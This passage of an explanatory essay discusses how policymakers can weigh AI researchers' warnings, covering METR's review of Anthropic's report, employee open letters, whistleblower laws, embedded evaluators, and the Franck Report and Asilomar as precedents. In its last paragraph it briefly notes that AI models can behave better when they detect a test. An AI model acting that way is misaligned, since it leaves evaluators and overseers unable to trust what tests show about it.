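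Outside evidence doesn't settle the question. Respondents to METR's survey, most of whom worked elsewhere, thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, but METR warns that such surveys tend to give higher figures than experiments. METR also criticised Anthropic's February report for focusing on whether AI could replace researchers completely. Progress could become much faster without complete replacement if AI ran every experiment and people only chose the overall direction.

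Within about two months, the same company said that Claude leads a quarter of the research and that Claude isn't close to replacing a researcher. A senator who heard only the first statement might think that machines had nearly taken over, while one who heard only the second might think that little had changed.

### What a signature is evidence of

Employees have also issued warnings together. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter now known as "Right to Warn". Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill. The signatories wrote that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking.

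Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to support open debate. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* notes that OpenAI had recently dissolved one of its best-known safety teams. The signatories were few, but they were describing contracts and working conditions, which employees know about first-hand.

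A July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had over a hundred times as many signatories. They say that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that this could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They ask the US government to support international work on "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

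*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. They include Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, but also a recruiter, a network engineer and a sales executive. A chief scientist has good evidence about how soon AI might automate research, but is not an expert on international agreements. Nor is the recruiter, whose signature is some evidence of the mood at the company.

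The signatories had different reasons for signing. One Anthropic employee wrote that the pace of AI development isn't yet dangerous, but that it's important to be able to slow down. An engineer at OpenAI feared every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. A Google scientist thought that a poorly planned attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good. It would be a mistake to assume that all three expect a catastrophe.

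The letter's wording made it easy for them to sign together. Nate Soares, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone, complained that readers could take "emerging risks" to mean today's badly contained models, while signatories might mean the end of humanity. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer supporters.

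Signing also took less courage than it had in 2024 because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, so it is weaker evidence that the signatories were acting against their own interests. Still, some evidently saw a risk, since almost a quarter of those on the first day's list withheld their names.

On the first evening, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. These rough figures, which thezvi quotes, use LinkedIn's employee counts. The gap probably reflects whom each company hires, and who was asked to sign, more than what its staff have seen. The other 90% of Anthropic's employees did not necessarily disagree with the letter, since many may not have heard about it that day.

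The letter is good evidence that many people who watch AI take over parts of their own work expect it to take over much more, and soon. It provides little support for any particular estimate of the chance of extinction.

Individual employees have given more informative testimony. Besides his estimate of more than 10%, Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both men lead teams that work on this problem, so they would know if their company had solved it. A government can believe them that the problem is unsolved without accepting Hubinger's estimate.

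### Whistleblowers and outside evaluators

Governments can make it safer for insiders to speak. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a substantial danger to the authorities. It protects people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who works on training speed and notices a problem may not qualify.

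Such laws work best when an employee has something specific to report, such as a failed test that managers have hidden. Coxon's warning was mostly a judgement about where the whole industry is heading, which an inspector can't confirm by asking for a document. These laws can't help if nobody inside the company has noticed the problem, and they can't easily stop managers from quietly denying a promotion to an employee who spoke up.

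Another remedy is to have independent evaluators work inside AI companies, as Amodei proposed in September 2026. He committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could read the logs while a test was still running. With the survey of 16 employees, for example, they could have questioned the eleven people whom Anthropic didn't contact.

METR began its official review of Anthropic's report on 6 March 2026 and delivered the final versions on 27 April. The review covers Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator that takes seven weeks to check one report may always be behind the newest models.

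METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the whole review. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block publication. But if a company can block a bad review, the public can't tell how many bad reviews there have been. Evaluators would be more independent if somebody other than the company chose them, paid them and decided when they could publish.

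Evaluators who spend months inside a company may also come to like its staff, adopt its assumptions or hope for a job there. Rotating them would help, though new arrivals would need time to learn how the company works. Evaluators would also need a wider range of skills than METR had for its review, including knowledge of biological weapons.

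## How earlier scientists judged the dangers of their own work

Other scientists have warned governments about the dangers of their own work, as physicists did in 1945 and molecular biologists in 1974. Enough time has passed to compare their warnings with what happened.

### The Franck Report

In June 1945, five weeks before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the University of Chicago, chaired by the Nobel-winning physicist James Franck, finished a secret report on what the United States should do with the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the report to a briefing on 2 June by the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago part of the bomb project and wanted its scientists to have a say in decisions. By then most of the work had moved away from Chicago. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011), this gave the Chicago scientists more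 time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos.

In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues wrote that they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy. They spoke up because hardly anyone else knew about the danger. They were well placed to make the report's technical claims.

| Technical claim in June 1945 | What happened |
|---|---|
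| Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. | The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. |
| They might draw even in eight to ten years. | The Soviet Union tested a full hydrogen bomb in 1955, but had fewer nuclear weapons than the United States until the 1970s. |
| The United States couldn't corner the world's uranium. | The Soviet Union found enough, much of it at first in Eastern Europe. |
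| Within ten years, a bomb might equal 20,000 tons of TNT. | The first test bomb was already about that powerful. In 1954 the United States tested one equal to 15 million tons. |

The estimate of three or four years was very good. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty. But the committee was also a little lucky. It based its estimate on the skill of Soviet scientists, who also had help from spies, including a physicist at Los Alamos who gave them the design of the plutonium bomb.

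The forecast of the bomb's power was much too low. The committee assumed a bomb with 20 kilograms of nuclear explosive, 6% of which would actually split. Splitting one kilogram releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT, so the bomb would equal

$$20 \times 0.06 \times 17{,}000 \approx 20{,}000 \text{ tons}$$

This was correct for the kind of bomb the committee had in mind. But the bomb of 1954 also got energy from fusing light atoms, and it was 750 times as powerful. Physicists at Los Alamos were already studying fusion bombs in 1945. So people who understood the technology as well as almost anyone underestimated how far it would advance in ten years, as most AI researchers have underestimated how much scores on AI benchmarks would rise.

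### Advice about Japan

The committee's main political claim was that the United States shouldn't drop the bomb on Japan without warning. It expected a surprise attack to set off an arms race and destroy the trust countries would need to agree on international control of nuclear weapons. It suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. This advice was about policy, so Kuhn's rule against taking scientific disputes to heads of state doesn't apply.

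Other physicists disagreed. On 16 June Compton, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence told the government that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. They leaned towards thinking that using the bomb would improve the prospects for peace. They also wrote that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Both groups were eminent scientists who knew much the same physics and disclaimed authority over policy, but they gave opposite advice.

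Compton also complained that Franck's committee hadn't mentioned the lives the bomb might save. The committee had mentioned them, but only to say that the loss of trust might outweigh them. Knowing nuclear physics doesn't help much with that judgement, which is partly about diplomacy and partly about values.

An arms race did follow the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and United Nations talks on international control failed. Vaynman (2005) wrote that the problems the committee raised were still unresolved sixty years later. These outcomes don't prove that the committee was also right about the surprise attack.

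But the committee also predicted that, without an agreement, the race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. So the arms race after Hiroshima doesn't show that a demonstration on an island would have prevented one. The committee thought only distrust stood in the way of an agreement, but Stalin had started a bomb project during the war, and many historians doubt he would have given up the bomb on any terms.

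Some of the committee's other political judgements are easier to check. For example, it doubted that Americans would support using an atomic bomb on civilians, because polls showed that they opposed using poison gas on Japan. But in a Gallup poll that August, 85% of respondents approved of the atomic bombings, though few of them had yet seen what the bombs did to people.

The committee also thought that fear of retaliation wouldn't protect the United States, because an enemy would be tempted to strike first. The only effective protection it saw, apart from international control, was to scatter industry and move people out of big cities. In 1946 the political scientist Bernard Brodie argued instead that the ability to retaliate could prevent a nuclear war. The United States never scattered its cities, and nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. That fits Brodie's view better, although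 luck may have played a large part.

### The pause in gene splicing

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They could then put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, which copied the DNA as it multiplied. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned in 1971 to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recounts how another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object to combining a tumour virus with something that grows in people's intestines. Berg put off the experiment. (Fredrickson is a valuable source but not a neutral one, because he directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, which paid for much of this research and regulated it.)

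In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They had no evidence that such experiments had hurt anyone, but they feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory or pass their new genes to other bacteria in the gut, with unpredictable effects.

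The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists from around the world met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that most of the research could resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to follow ordinary rules, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. The riskiest permitted experiments required air locks, showers, and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including any that used toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

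Only four or five people voted against the provisional statement. Two of them, James Watson and Stanley Cohen, had signed the call for a pause seven months earlier. Watson urged the meeting to end the pause without the strict rules one panel had proposed, and another biologist asked him what had changed.

### Who and what Asilomar left out

Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, thought the wrong people were writing the rules. He asked that panel's members to raise their hands if they had experience with organisms that can cause epidemics. According to Fredrickson, they "rather sheepishly admitted" that they probably all had too little.

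Berg, Baltimore and colleagues say in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* that they invited experts on the hazards as well as people doing or planning the research. Anderson and a colleague presented evidence that K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass genes to other gut bacteria. But the debate moved too fast for most participants to absorb this evidence.

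In the final statement, Berg and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria survive in the outside world, and that molecular biologists don't generally do the experiments to find out. They called for joint research with specialists in infection and microbial ecology. An AI researcher does something similar when telling a senator which parts of a forecast need an economist.

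The organisers of Asilomar also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, and the lawyers they invited talked mostly about regulation and liability. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists couldn't regulate the work wisely alone and that the public should take part, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. One critic in Time's *Doomsday* compared the scientists to arsonists who had formed their own fire brigade. Britain later gave laboratory workers' trade unions seats on the committee that oversaw such research.

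### Falmouth

Two years after Asilomar, a microbiologist complained in the Harvard Crimson article *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* that epidemiology and evolution were still "grossly underrepresented" in the debate over recombinant DNA. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met molecular biologists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether recombinant DNA could turn the E. coli strain K-12 into a germ that causes epidemics.

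They knew that to cause an outbreak, a gut bacterium has to survive stomach acid, cling to the gut wall, compete with the bacteria already there, make its host ill and spread to other people. K-12 came from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it was bad at most of these things. When volunteers swallowed it, it usually disappeared within days. Researchers had also tried and failed to make it harmful by giving it genes from bacteria that cause disease.

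Suppose that K-12 lacks three of the necessary abilities, and that a random piece of foreign DNA has a 1-in-10,000 chance of supplying any particular one. If the chances are independent, the probability that three random pieces supply all three is

$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

These numbers are invented, but they show why people who knew how germs cause disease were much less worried than people who knew how genes move. The argument covers only accidents, though. Someone who deliberately chose the right genes wouldn't depend on these odds, so the argument offered no reassurance about weapons, which Asilomar had left off its agenda.

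After the workshop, some of the scientists who had called for the pause said their fears had been exaggerated. They cited the agreement among infectious-disease specialists when they opposed bills in Congress to regulate the research. The NIH substantially relaxed its rules at the end of 1978.

Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the workshop's narrow finding had become a general reassurance by the time it reached the public. Soon after the workshop, its chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, wrote to the NIH that the participants unanimously agreed K-12 couldn't become an epidemic germ. But some participants still worried that K-12 might pass its new genes to wild strains, which do thrive in the gut. A bacterium that made a hormone or a toxin might also harm a laboratory worker without causing an epidemic.

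Some participants wrote to the NIH to correct the impression of general agreement. The press and the scientists who lobbied Congress mostly repeated the reassuring part, and the full proceedings didn't appear until May 1978. Wright attributes this largely to the interests of researchers, who wanted to avoid legislation, and of companies, which saw commercial promise in the technique.

Her criticism doesn't imply that K-12 was dangerous, and the specialists' main conclusion has held up well. Companies have used *E. coli* to make insulin since the 1980s, and nobody has traced an epidemic to K-12, although critics told the NIH in 1979 that some disabled strains had survived in people at higher levels than predicted. The mistake was that others used the specialists' conclusion to answer questions the workshop hadn't settled. It would be a similar mistake to hear that an AI model can't design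 a new virus by itself and conclude that it can't help a person make a known one.

### Whether the caution was reasonable

The pause was not necessarily a mistake, even though the early fears now look exaggerated. Fredrickson argues that people should judge Asilomar by what its participants could have known, not by the absence of disasters since then or the enormous benefits of the research. Berg defended the pause in similar terms in March 1977, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

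This defence is mostly convincing. The pause delayed certain kinds of research by about seven months, while the harm it might have prevented included an epidemic, so it made sense even if the chance of harm was small. Many of the experiments that could have settled the question were the ones that seemed dangerous. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that many of the hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected, and they recommended regular meetings to reassess them.

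The defence is weaker for the strict rules that lasted for years after the pause. Anderson and his colleague had already presented some of the relevant evidence at Asilomar. If more people there had understood infectious disease, the scientists might have learned in 1975 much of what they accepted in 1977.

### What carries over to AI

In both cases the people who made the technology noticed the danger before almost anyone else, because they knew what it could do. But they needed other specialists for some of the most important judgements about how dangerous it was. Physicists could say how soon another country might build a bomb, but not whether it would use one. Most of the molecular biologists who knew which genes they could put into a bacterium couldn't say whether it would then make anyone ill.

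The physicists greatly underestimated how powerful bombs would become, while the biologists overestimated the danger from K-12. So a senator can't tell from these cases whether Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction is too high or too low.

Two famous cases are too few to generalise from, and people remember them partly because the scientists spoke up. The people who make a technology aren't always the first to see its dangers. Chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 as a safer refrigerant. In 1974 two university chemists who weren't involved in making CFCs worked out that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and manufacturers disputed this for years. To learn how often makers recognise dangers, historians would have to choose a set of technologies without regard to how each turned out.

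AI is also far more commercial than gene splicing was in 1975. Most of the scientists at Asilomar worked at universities or public institutes, and the day after the conference an NIH committee adopted its provisional rules for laboratories with federal funding. No agency has similar leverage over AI companies, whose employees may own shares that would lose value in a pause. But gene splicing attracted commercial interest too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes an early experiment that both heightened fears about safety and encouraged entrepreneurs. Katja Grace of AI Impacts also considers commercial involvement in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study of what the episode might teach people worried about AI.

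Another difference is that doctors had studied gut bacteria for decades before Falmouth, whereas nobody has comparable experience with machines more capable than people. AI models can also behave better when they detect a test, which K-12 could not do. Specialists in other fields can still judge narrower questions about AI, such as whether a model's instructions for making a virus would work, as infectious-disease experts judged the risks of K-12.
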